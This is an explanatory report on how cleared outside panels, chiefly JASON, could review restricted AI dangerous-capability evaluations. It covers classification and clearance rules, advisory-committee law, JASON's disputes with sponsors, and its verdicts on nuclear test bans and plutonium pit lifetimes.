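# Cleared scientific advisory panels as a model for reviewing restricted AI evaluations

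## Why secret tests need outside reviewers, and what a cleared panel is

AI developers and government agencies test whether new AI models could help someone carry out a serious attack, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. The testers usually announce their conclusion but often withhold the evidence, because the questions, answers and methods could also help an attacker. Other scientists then cannot check the conclusion, and the public has to trust a body that may have an interest in the result.

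Governments faced this problem long before AI, with nuclear weapons, ciphers and dangerous viruses. One response was the cleared panel, a group of outside scientists given legal access to secret material so that they can judge it and report. The verdict is the panel's stated conclusion. The sponsor is the agency or company that requests the review, pays for it and usually controls the report.

The problem arose again in the first week of December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes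 and breaks codes for the US government, had joined two other federal offices in a similarly calm statement. The same day, it urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to new encryption, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). It also called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

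An outside cryptographer can't judge how worried to be without knowing how an attack works and what it would cost to run, and nobody has published either.

### What the testers do, and what they hold back

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. It usually starts from a description of the attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives a worked example in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 wants to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. The testers assume that many such people would get stuck on specialized laboratory techniques, so they ask the model to find the faults in virology experiments, as a stand-in for the advice a trained specialist could give.

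They set a threshold before running the test. In the example, the threshold is 60%, the score of human novices. A model that scores below it almost certainly lacks the dangerous skill, because a multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only weak evidence of danger and a reason to test further.

The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, training or repeated tries. A low score can therefore result from either a weak model or too little effort in testing. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off. The model beat every human expert's score on the knowledge tests, and its results on tasks it had to carry out as an agent were strong but less conclusive.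 With the filters on, the model might have refused many questions and scored low despite having the same knowledge. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the skill of the user.

Testers can withhold almost any part of this, and each omission costs the reader something different:

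- **Tasks and answers.** McCaslin and colleagues print a specimen of acceptable redaction. The question asks for a way to enhance some trait of a pathogen by genetic modification, with the trait and the pathogen blacked out. The model answer has lost about 600 words of laboratory protocol. A reader can see what kind of task it was and roughly how long, but has no idea whether the protocol would work.
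- **Transcripts**, the step-by-step records of what the model did. Without them nobody outside can tell a model that lacked the skill from one whose software tools broke halfway through.
- **Scores.** A bare "below the level of concern" hides whether the model missed by a little or a lot.
- **Thresholds.** If the line is secret, so is the meaning of having crossed it, and a reader cannot rule out that someone moved it after seeing the results.

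A restricted evaluation is one whose tasks, methods or results are classified or withheld from the public. The US government now has a classified benchmark for hacking ability, with a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The more open part of federal testing may also become less public. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian tester of AI models, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

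There are good reasons to withhold a recipe for a pathogen, but secrecy can also hide flaws in a test. Even published research may go unchecked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reviewed ten published AI safety papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and was read by one person, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Still, if checks are that uncommon when nothing prevents them, they are unlikely to happen without being arranged when the evidence is restricted.

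McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body, and publish that body's statement about them. A cleared panel applies the same idea to secrets that the state protects by law, which requires a good deal of formal procedure.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classification is a government's formal decision that a piece of information is secret. *The Protection of Classified Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) sets out the American rules, which come mainly from a 2009 executive order. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, and only if it concerns a listed subject, such as cryptology, weapons of mass destruction or scientific matters that bear on national security. The official must also have reason to expect that its release would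 cause "damage" (Confidential), "serious damage" (Secret) or "exceptionally grave damage" (Top Secret). Officials may not classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. Congress created a separate system for information about nuclear weapons, with its own category called "Restricted Data".

A new document that restates classified information takes on the classification of its source. A panel report that describes Top Secret test results is therefore Top Secret, even if the panel's members think the public should know what it says. Outsiders get only the unclassified summary, which may be published once the owner of the classified information has cleared it.

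A person needs a security clearance to read such material. A clearance is a government's finding that someone may be given secret information up to a stated level. About 4.3 million people held one in October 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016). But a clearance only makes someone eligible for access. The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that an assigned task requires that particular information. Access to information about intelligence sources and especially sensitive programs requires stricter vetting and is limited to fewer people.

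A person can get a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them for a specific piece of work. Investigators then check the candidate's background, and a federal employee weighs the findings under 13 headings, which include foreign influence, finances, drug use and past handling of protected information. In 2015, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took up to 134 days at the NSA and up to 395 days at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. With few exceptions, only US citizens qualify, which rules out many of the AI researchers who work in the United States.

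The agency can also take a clearance away. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, vetting now continues for as long as a person holds a clearance. Automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases, and an alert can lead to suspension or revocation. Someone who loses a clearance can appeal, usually to a board or judge inside the same agency, but courts generally don't review these decisions.

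Under these rules together, a reviewer's independence looks rather fragile. The agency under review may also sponsor the reviewer's clearance, decide what the reviewer needs to know and rule on what the reviewer may say afterwards. Even without bad faith, the agency could read "need to know" narrowly enough to withhold an awkward file, and the panel may never learn that the file exists.

### Secrets that belong to a company

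Companies own most AI models and many of the test results. The government can classify information only if it owns, produces or controls it, so a company's results are not classified just because they are dangerous. (The main exception is data on nuclear weapon design, over which the government claims authority no matter who produced them.) Companies protect their secrets mostly through contracts. An outside reviewer who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit and the loss of access, while a person who leaks classified information may face prosecution.

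This makes company secrets easier to share, but also easier to withhold. A company can show its transcripts to a foreign scientist without a background investigation, or publish them all. It can also end the arrangement when the contract runs out, and no declassification date will require it to release the files. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic cut an incident from a published risk report, although its own model, Claude, had rated that incident among the most informative about the model's alignment.

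Some tests involve both government and company secrets. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The agency could not share certain classified information and the company would not share its users' conversations, so they generated hundreds of artificial test prompts from examples the agency supplied. That was a sensible way to test the filter, but a panel auditing the result would need a security clearance to see the agency's information and a contract with the company to see its data.

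### Three legal forms

American agencies that want outside advice on secret matters have mostly turned to one of three kinds of body. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the government since 1960, works under a contract held by a non-profit company, and its members do most of their work over the summer. The National Academy of Sciences is a private society that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government on request, and it runs its own review of its committees' drafts. The third kind is the federal advisory committee, which Congress, a president or an agency sets up to get outside expertise, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

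| | Contractor group (JASON) | Chartered private academy | Federal advisory committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | The group itself | The academy, which posts the names for public comment | Usually the agency that receives the advice |
| Who owns the report | The sponsor, which decides on release | The academy, though the government decides what in it is classified | The government |
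| What the law makes public | Nothing automatically; outsiders can request unclassified reports | The report, or a shortened version without the secrets | Notices of meetings, minutes and papers, apart from exempt material |

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 out of suspicion of closed meetings. Many citizens and members of Congress thought that advisory committees escaped proper control and failed to represent the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010). The act therefore requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and presumes that anyone may attend meetings. Agencies can close all or part of a meeting to protect secrets under a separate law, the Government in the Sunshine Act, according to a brochure from GSA, the agency that oversees the committees. ACUS's *Federal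 Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from a federal body that studies administrative procedure, notes that the act contains no conflict-of-interest rules for members, most of whom instead come under the general criminal statute for government employees.

Neither of the other two forms has to meet in the open this way. GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* excludes committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates from its definition of an advisory committee, and the Academy instead follows lighter disclosure rules that Congress added in 1997. Groups assembled by a private contractor generally fall outside the act altogether.

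The three panels in the table differ in who chooses their members as well as in how open they are. The advisory committee publishes the most about itself, but its sponsor chooses its members. JASON has no obligations to the public and picks its own members, so a sponsor that dislikes its advice can decline to hire it but cannot fill it with sympathetic members. Whether openness or independent selection does more to reassure a skeptical outsider is partly an empirical question.

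### How to tell whether a verdict held up

A verdict on secret evidence is of little use unless people who cannot see the evidence have some reason to believe the verdict. Standing means how far those people accept the verdict and whether later evidence supports it. It depends on the answers to three questions, which apply to any panel.

*Did the sponsor act on the verdict?* This is usually the easiest question to answer, since budgets, treaties and product releases leave records. The answer is also the easiest to misread, because a sponsor may follow a panel's advice when it had already decided what to do and wanted a respected group to endorse it.

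One way to judge a cleared panel is to see whether its verdict is accepted by critics who have the technical knowledge to doubt it, no access to the secrets and no stake in agreeing. These critics may accept the verdict because the panel explained its reasoning well, or only because they know and respect its members. The reason matters because respect for particular people does not carry over to the next panel.

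*Did later open evidence bear it out?* This is the only question about whether the panel was right. The answer can take decades, because some files stay classified for 25 years or longer, and sometimes it never comes. Warnings are especially hard to score. If a panel finds that a model could help someone build a weapon, and the developer then doesn't release it, no attack using the model will happen, whether the panel was right or wrong.

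## How JASON reviews secret work

JASON meets every summer and its members stay for many years, whereas most cleared panels form to answer one question and then disband. A group of physicists founded it with Pentagon money. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one of the founders, came up with the idea of naming it after the Greek hero, according to a notice on the group's history from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

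The journalist Ann Finkbeiner, who wrote that history, reported in *Science* in 2019 that JASON had about 65 members and was doing 13 studies that year. More than half of its studies were classified. Members reportedly earned $1,200 a day, or about $36,000 for someone who worked every weekday of a six-week summer. Few members can have needed this money to live on. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) described them all as tenured professors at major research universities at the time.

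### From a question to a report

Any government agency with a technical question and funding can order a JASON study under an umbrella contract that the Pentagon keeps with MITRE, the non-profit company that runs JASON's affairs. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official who described the arrangement as a set of "mini-contracts", one for each study. JASON's members take up the year's questions at a spring meeting, then do most of the work over about six weeks in summer, in a secure building in San Diego.

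MITRE's job includes security. The Pentagon expects JASON's contractor to maintain a sensitive compartmented information facility, a set of rooms accredited for the most closely held intelligence, and to manage clearances up to that level, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). Keeping the same people cleared from year to year saves time. A new panel might wait months for vetting, whereas JASON's members can start as soon as the sponsor accepts that they have a need to know. Members pointed out in a public talk that long service also helps the group remember earlier problems and how people solved them (slides by Kemp, Prince and colleagues, *JASON Report*, 2024).

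JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) lets anyone follow a study from start to finish. The study used only unclassified material, so it doesn't show how JASON works in secure rooms, but the sponsor published nearly everything else in the report. The Pentagon's research and engineering office wanted to know how close anyone was to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Its officials wrote that the country "must develop the science base" for such machines, and they asked JASON four questions. Had researchers made the breakthroughs that a general intelligence would need to acquire knowledge? Had they made enough progress on reasoning and planning in open-ended situations? Did anyone understand human social thinking well enough to build machines that people would trust and that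 could represent their users' goals? And could anyone verify that these systems would do what people wanted?

Seventeen people from the Pentagon and its research agencies, the National Science Foundation, universities and Google briefed JASON on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. David Han, an official in the sponsoring office, arranged the briefings. JASON chooses its own members, but the sponsor has a large say in whom they hear. This is a weakness in the design, although nothing suggests that Han misused it. In a classified study the sponsor's influence must be greater still, because outsiders who might offer a different view can't be told what the question is.

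After the briefings, the members doing the study write a draft and other members criticize it. The report is due by 1 October. Any publication comes later. The AI report is dated January 2017, and a study from the summer of 2023 came out in March 2024.

JASON's answers on AI were mostly negative. It found rapid progress in one domain after another but no general breakthrough. Self-driving cars could cope with some open-ended situations, but JASON did not count them as a step toward general intelligence. It answered "No" to the question about trust, though it saw considerable potential in machines that could represent their users' goals and plans. Methods for verifying AI systems were immature. It recommended that the Pentagon spend modestly on general intelligence and put more into AI that helps people do their work. It also wrote that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential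 threat from AI "at best uninformed".

JASON's finding on verification has held up well. It explained that deep neural networks, the layered models behind most recent progress, fail in ways that engineers have little intuition for, and it called them weak on reliability and resistance to attack. Its view of general intelligence has aged badly, because it expected deep learning to have only a modest effect there, and within a decade developers had used deep learning to build the general-purpose models that governments now test for their ability to help with hacking and weapons. JASON did say that it was describing the field as it stood in 2016, but it did not say how long its conclusions were likely to hold, which readers of such a review want to know.

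The report also names its briefers but not the members who wrote it. A reader can't tell how many of them worked on AI.

### Who owns the result

The agency that commissions a study owns the report, as Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* explains. The agency may publish the report, act on it, ignore it, or prevent anyone else from reading it.

An agency can withhold a JASON report without classifying it. In 2016 JASON wrote an unclassified report for the Department of Agriculture on new ways to evaluate crop production. The department refused to release it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. Its lawyers relied on an exemption for advice that officials use in making decisions, Aftergood found. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used the same exemption to withhold "Counterspace", another unclassified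 JASON report from 2016, and added that the report contained export-controlled information about arms. DARPA rejected an appeal in 2019, according to FAS. Almost any advice to an agency could fit this exemption, so people who request an unclassified JASON report may not get it.

### Why the members choose one another

The sponsor writes the question, arranges much of the evidence and owns the result. JASON controls little else besides who does the analysis. If an agency could appoint even a few members, it would have a say at every stage, including the internal criticism of drafts.

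In 2020, FAS argued for letting JASON choose its own members by comparing it with the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory committee to which the Trump administration had recently appointed political allies. Nobody outside JASON could appoint allies to it in this way. FAS also sensibly cautioned that independence and expertise do not guarantee that JASON's members will be right.

There is some evidence that JASON's members use their freedom. In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, asked JASON how to protect research that might help a foreign military. Congress had required the foundation to look into the matter. Four of the foundation's six questions concerned how to identify "areas of concern", and two of those presupposed that it would keep a list. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) advised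 against trying to maintain a comprehensive list. It argued that the foundation should judge individual proposals instead, because two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks. The talk by Kemp and colleagues gave the example of a clock. An extremely precise clock that exists only as a concept may be harmless, while a less precise one that fits in a liter and has already worked in orbit could matter to military satellites.

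JASON also warned that formal controls would raise the cost of research and drive some people out of it. NSF published the report anyway.

The AI study had a similar outcome. An office wanted a science base for general intelligence, and JASON advised spending modestly on it. JASON also objected to the Pentagon's phrase "autonomous weapons". In a passage that FAS quoted, it wrote that the phrase might confuse the public, because the weapons follow complicated rules and do not set their own goals.

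Both reports show that JASON sometimes tells a paying sponsor that it asked the wrong question. They can't show how often this happens, because a sponsor agreed to publish each one, and sponsors who can't tolerate contradiction presumably publish less.

### The break with DARPA

A group that chooses its own successors may keep choosing people like itself. DARPA, which held the JASON contract for many years, made this criticism during the dispute that nearly ended the group in 2002.

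Late in 2001, DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley technology executives and an engineer. JASON refused, saying the three did not meet its membership standards. DARPA then complained that the group was too focused on physics and canceled the contract. JASON's budget was then about $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Department of Energy and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group.

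The short break ended on 10 May 2002, when JASON signed a $3.3 million contract with the Pentagon office that oversees DARPA. Its chairman, the physicist Steven Koonin, told Physics Today that the group had about 15 studies to work on and that about half of its work was classified. As far as the published accounts show, JASON did not admit the three nominees in exchange for the new contract. But it had learned that a sponsor could threaten to close the group even without the power to appoint its members.

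Citing high standards was not an adequate answer to DARPA's complaint. It would answer a request to admit weaker members, but it does little to answer a request for members from other fields, since a group made up largely of physicists may well recognize excellence most easily in physics. JASON's defenders could point out that Physics Today described members from a variety of disciplines, and that by 2011 the incoming head was a biochemist, Gerald Joyce. Physics Today's *Exploring JASON’s past, present, and future* (2011) noted that Joyce thought attendance was the bigger problem, since many members came only sporadically because of other commitments.

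Critics have also called the group too male. JASON can answer that it chooses people for their ability, and women have had visible roles in its recent work. Kate Scholberg co-led the study of research security, and Rachel Segalman joined the public talk about it. But two examples are weak evidence about a group of about 70, and JASON doesn't publicize its membership, so outsiders can't check how far either criticism still applies.

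### The cancellation of 2019

The second crisis came from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had rescued JASON in the first and was then led by Michael Griffin. The Pentagon's umbrella contract with MITRE was due to expire on 31 March 2019. Officials had started work on a new five-year contract the previous November and had asked for bids. On 28 March they wrote to MITRE that they were canceling the competition because the office now needed only one study and a contract for many studies made no economic sense.

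The stated reason is odd because one office's needs are a poor measure of the demand for JASON. The umbrella contract served the whole government, and other agencies used it to order about 15 studies a year, according to Defense One. A person who knew the program told Defense One that nobody could run it on a single study. The Pentagon replied that it had not terminated the contract, but it was letting the contract lapse. The research and engineering office would not answer questions about the decision, Aftergood reported. It remains unknown whether unwelcome advice lay behind the decision.

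JASON survived because it had other customers and supporters in Congress. Representative Jim Cooper, who chaired the House subcommittee that covers nuclear weapons, made the decision to cancel JASON's contract public at a hearing on 9 April. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), told Cooper that her agency had JASON studies under way and was interested in keeping the group going. Within about two weeks, the agency had invited bids to take over the contract. On 3 May, FAS reported, senators and representatives of both parties wrote to the acting defense secretary that the cancellation could damage national security, and asked for a permanent home for the group.

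The NNSA awarded its $5 million contract in June. The contract covered three studies, including a classified one on how the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons age, and the agency later extended it for up to a year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. The rescue was generous but uncomfortable, because JASON's existence depended for a time on an agency whose weapons work the group was reviewing.

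Congress then directed the Defense Department to consult JASON "on an ongoing basis" about science, technology and national security, including ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats", a phrase broad enough to cover dangerous AI. FAS reported in late 2020 that the department had still requested no JASON funding for fiscal year 2021 and that the House had added $3 million for the group's overhead. In early 2021 the Pentagon awarded MITRE a new umbrella contract worth up to about $47 million. The official announcement, reprinted by Defense Daily, named the Pentagon's acquisition office as the customer, rather than the research office that had dropped JASON.

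The two disputes suggest that choosing its own members protects the content of JASON's advice much better than it protects the group's survival. Both times, JASON kept control of its membership but needed another part of the government to fund it. A panel with a single sponsor would probably have had to give in to that sponsor or close.

### Candid advice that the public can't read

The case for letting sponsors own the reports is that they will then ask harder questions. An official who suspects that an expensive program rests on bad physics takes less risk in asking outsiders to review it if they report back privately. The scientists can also write more bluntly, because they don't have to worry that a sentence will look bad in a newspaper or help a rival agency in a budget fight. JASON's chair in 2019, the physicist and chemist Russell Hemley, told National Public Radio that the group's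 independence and range of talent often led it to original solutions.

Outsiders can't easily test this claim, because the most candid reports are probably unreleased. Support from Congress is some evidence for it. Some of the lawmakers who defended JASON in 2019 sat on committees that can read secret material, and they wrote that members of Congress had long relied on its advice. They had less reason than a sponsor to flatter the group. But they were vouching for JASON as an institution, so an outsider can learn little from their letter about any particular verdict.

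The public usually doesn't learn what question a classified JASON study addressed, and may not know that the study exists. In a 2006 review of JASON's history, the Federation of American Scientists noted that the group's impact was hard to assess because its meetings were closed and most of its publications were classified. People who can't read a JASON report therefore have to base their trust in it on the reputation of the group's members, most of whom are anonymous.

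JASON's terms could work well for an agency or AI company that wants to learn privately whether its tests are sound. But they do nothing to reassure the public unless the sponsor promises, before it knows the panel's conclusions, to publish at least a summary, and JASON's standard arrangement doesn't include that promise.

### JASON in 2026

JASON still exists, but its contract is running out. The Pentagon extended the period for placing orders under the 2021 umbrella contract from 31 March to 27 August 2026, and by March orders had used 98% of the contract's ceiling, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of federal contracts. The database also lists an order under that contract that pays MITRE up to $7.0 million to manage the group from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2027.

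In May 2026 the Pentagon began seeking a successor to JASON's current contract. Its notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, describes a group of about 70 scholars that meets at least four times a year. The Pentagon plans to accept bids only from university-affiliated research centers and from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which universities, non-profit groups or companies run for the government, usually for one main agency. It cited the need for unbiased research. There may be few bidders, since MITRE was the only one in 2021. No award was publicly known by early December 2026. The existing order should keep the group running until the end of February, but it's unclear whether agencies can still commission new studies.

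JASON has published the 2017 report on AI for the Pentagon and another on AI in health care. Neither examined the kind of restricted evaluation that governments and companies now run, and no later JASON report on AI is known to be public. Because so much of JASON's work is secret, this is only weak evidence that it hasn't studied the subject.

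## JASON's verdicts on nuclear weapons

JASON's studies of nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for an audit of restricted AI tests. The weapons laboratories hold secret data about weapons they designed, and their budgets depend partly on what they say the data mean. JASON examined those data in 1995, 2006 and 2009, and the public can read summaries of its verdicts.

A modern American warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium core, the pit, until its atoms begin to split. A little hydrogen gas inside the pit then fuses and gives off neutrons that split many more atoms, a process called boosting. The primary must release enough energy to ignite the second stage, or the weapon fails. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts, and a third laboratory, Sandia, handles the electronics and other non-nuclear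 parts. The United States last tested a warhead by exploding it in 1992. Since then, the laboratories have had to rely on old test records, smaller experiments and computer models.

### What small nuclear tests would add

In the spring of 1993, the weapons laboratories asked Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary to approve 15 more nuclear tests, the most that the law then allowed. The physicist Frank von Hippel attended the meeting where they made their case, at O'Leary's invitation, and described it in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019). The laboratories had argued that their designs produced so much power for their weight that nobody could keep them working without tests. Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, were skeptical, and O'Leary was not persuaded. As von Hippel remembers it, Sandia's director then told her that the laboratories could accept an end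 to testing if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

President Clinton sided with O'Leary and extended the pause in testing. By 1995, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a treaty to ban tests, and officials in Washington were arguing about whether it should allow very small ones. The Pentagon wanted to keep the right to set off explosions equal to 500 tons of TNT, according to The Independent. The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, asked JASON how much tests of various sizes would add to confidence in the weapons.

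Sidney Drell, the Stanford physicist who chaired the study, brought in four people with long careers at the weapons laboratories as full authors. Three had designed primaries or second stages, and the fourth was a retired vice president of Sandia. This account comes from *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* by Garwin (1995), a co-author of the study who had worked on the design of a 10-megaton test explosion in 1952. People with this experience could tell when a briefing left something out, but they also made the panel less of an outside body. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, had complained in *Stockpile Stewardship* that many members of an earlier JASON study, also chaired by Drell, were too close to the Energy Department to count as independent.

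The panel reviewed each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. It examined how the laboratories had developed and certified the weapon, any signs of aging, and the margin, which is the gap between the lowest yield the laboratories expected from the primary and the lowest yield the weapon needed from it to work. The records covered more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about 150 of them of modern types in the previous 20 years. The panel also reviewed past faults that had required a nuclear test to resolve. Most came from incomplete design work, and the panel was satisfied that the laboratories had corrected them.

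Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, concluded that the country could have high confidence in its weapons and that small tests would add rather little to it:

| Largest explosion allowed | What a test could show | JASON's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pounds of TNT (a "hydronuclear" test) | Whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion | Needs drastic changes to the primary, and the arsenal did not need the check |
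| 100 tons | Some of the fission that comes before boosting | A partial and possibly misleading guide to performance |
| 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | Of some use, but only if the tests never stop |
| More than about 10,000 tons | Whether a repair to a very serious fault works | Possibly necessary one day, though JASON did not expect it |

Supporters of 500-ton tests told JASON that a primary that ignites its boost gas in a reduced test will probably also give full yield. JASON accepted that this could give some confidence. But people were worried about the weapons that factories would have to rebuild decades later, perhaps with different methods, and tests in the 1990s could reveal little about those. The country would therefore have to keep testing indefinitely, and the treaty would limit the size of explosions without banning them. Garwin added that a reduced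 test will miss faults if the start of the burn is less sensitive to small defects than the full yield is, and will fail good weapons if it is more sensitive.

JASON was less sure about the distant future, warning that accumulated changes in aging parts, combined with new manufacturing processes, might eventually leave too little margin. It therefore asked for steady funding to inspect and rebuild the weapons, and said the United States should be ready to leave the treaty if a serious fault appeared. It had not studied in detail how to detect very small tests by a country cheating on the treaty.

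The Energy Department owned the four-page summary and had not yet cleared it for release when Drell began briefing senior officials, including the laboratory heads. On 4 August a senator read an excerpt aloud to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. Garwin recounted that the department released the full text the same day. The Senate kept the money in the bill.

In September, a senator who had quoted the report in that debate criticized it in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1995), calling it "a political report, not a technical report", with conclusions settled in advance. The senator also said that nuclear testing was outside JASON's expertise, which is hard to accept given the list of authors. The senator's claim that some members of the study group favored hydronuclear tests is harder for outsiders to dismiss, although Garwin described a consensus on the details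 and the summary records no dissent. The passage that the senator quoted to show JASON's support endorsed only experiments "that do not reach criticality", which cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction. According to the same passage, underground tests too small to start boosting had limited value.

On 11 August 1995, a week after the summary came out, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. JASON's report very probably contributed to this decision, but the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) did not mention the group. Clinton cited assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors. His conditions, including continued weapons research and a right to withdraw, closely resemble JASON's advice, though the research program was already government policy and withdrawal clauses are standard.

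The directors' agreement is also weaker evidence for JASON's verdict than it looks. Von Hippel found in late 1993 that a White House official was enforcing a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year, and each director had named the facilities that their laboratory would need to support a treaty. The directors may have been convinced, but their laboratories were also well funded in return for their consent.

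Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, but it needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate and failed to win even a majority there in 1999. Doubts about keeping weapons reliable without tests were one of several reasons. Later experience has supported JASON's technical judgment. When von Hippel wrote in 2019, 27 years after the last test, the laboratories were still certifying each type of weapon and reporting no need to resume testing.

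### How long a plutonium core lasts

Plutonium is radioactive, so a pit slowly damages itself in storage. When an atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking nearby atoms out of place. Many of the displaced atoms settle back into position, a process called annealing. Helium collects in tiny bubbles, and americium, uranium and neptunium build up in the metal. The worry was that the remaining damage might eventually weaken the primary too much to ignite the second stage.

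A great deal of money depended on when that day would come. The factory that had made pits in quantity closed in 1989, and the NNSA was considering how to restore production. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* traces JASON's review of this work to a 2005 request from Congress, but JASON's members had already begun to study it. They heard briefings from July 2004 to June 2006, including separate sessions on the old test data and on the statistics, so the laboratories could change their program in response to criticism before they finished.

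*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) described the evidence the laboratories had used, starting with the records of past nuclear tests, some of which had used older pits. If age weakened a primary, the test results might show it. Some of the measurements were accurate to between 1% and 3%, but accuracy had varied over the years. JASON judged that the laboratories had learned all they could from these records, and that the records showed no sign of aging that would harm the arsenal within a century.

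The laboratories also needed to know how the metal itself changed. They cut samples from pits that were 15 to 44 years old. To simulate older metal, they mixed in plutonium-238, which decays hundreds of times faster than ordinary weapons plutonium, and produced samples with damage equivalent to about 65 years of aging. Speeding up the decay doesn't automatically speed up the metal's self-repair, so a sample could be more damaged than a real pit of the same nominal age. The researchers tried to match the two processes by storing samples at different temperatures. JASON found similar changes in density and strength in the naturally and artificially aged metal, and thought the laboratories had accounted well for the remaining differences in composition.

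Some kinds of damage mattered more than others. The change in the mix of elements was the best understood, and on its own would have allowed lifetimes of several hundred to more than a thousand years, depending on the weapon. Metals in nuclear reactors sometimes swell as holes form inside them, but nobody had seen this in aged plutonium, and there were theoretical reasons to think it would not happen. Changes in strength were more of a problem. Old plutonium was stronger than new plutonium in laboratory tests, but those tests squeezed or stretched it slowly, while an implosion deforms it at very high speed and pressure. JASON did not know whether it could infer much about a real explosion from the measured change.

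The laboratories then put the changes into computer models of each primary and calculated how its performance would decline. Their method compares the margin, *M*, with the total uncertainty in the calculation, *U*. A weapon is acceptable as long as *M* is larger than *U*, and its lifetime ends when they become equal. In the simplest case the margin shrinks by a known amount *S* each year and the uncertainty stays the same. The lifetime is then:

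*T* = (*M*₀ − *U*₀) / *S*

where *M*₀ and *U*₀ are the values for a new pit. Real margins are secret, but invented numbers show how the formula behaves. A weapon with a margin of 10 units, an uncertainty of 4 and a loss of 0.05 a year has a lifetime of 120 years. With a margin of only 5 it has 20 years, although its plutonium ages no faster. If the true uncertainty is 5, the first weapon still has 100 years and the second has none. JASON made the same point about weapons with low margins, whose calculated lifetimes depended heavily on how the analyst treated errors. It concluded that aging mattered less than keeping the margins large, for instance by changing the boost gas.

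JASON endorsed the laboratories' method and found that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", somewhat longer than the 85 years in the NNSA announcement. For the other types, the laboratories had proposed or begun clear remedies. These lifetimes are minimums, so they do not predict that pits will fail at 100 years. The published summary doesn't explain why JASON preferred the higher figure, and the two figures were soon confused. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* gave 85 years as JASON's finding. It also quoted a 2008 memo in which the secretaries of energy and defense put the minimum at 85 to 100 years, depending on the warhead.

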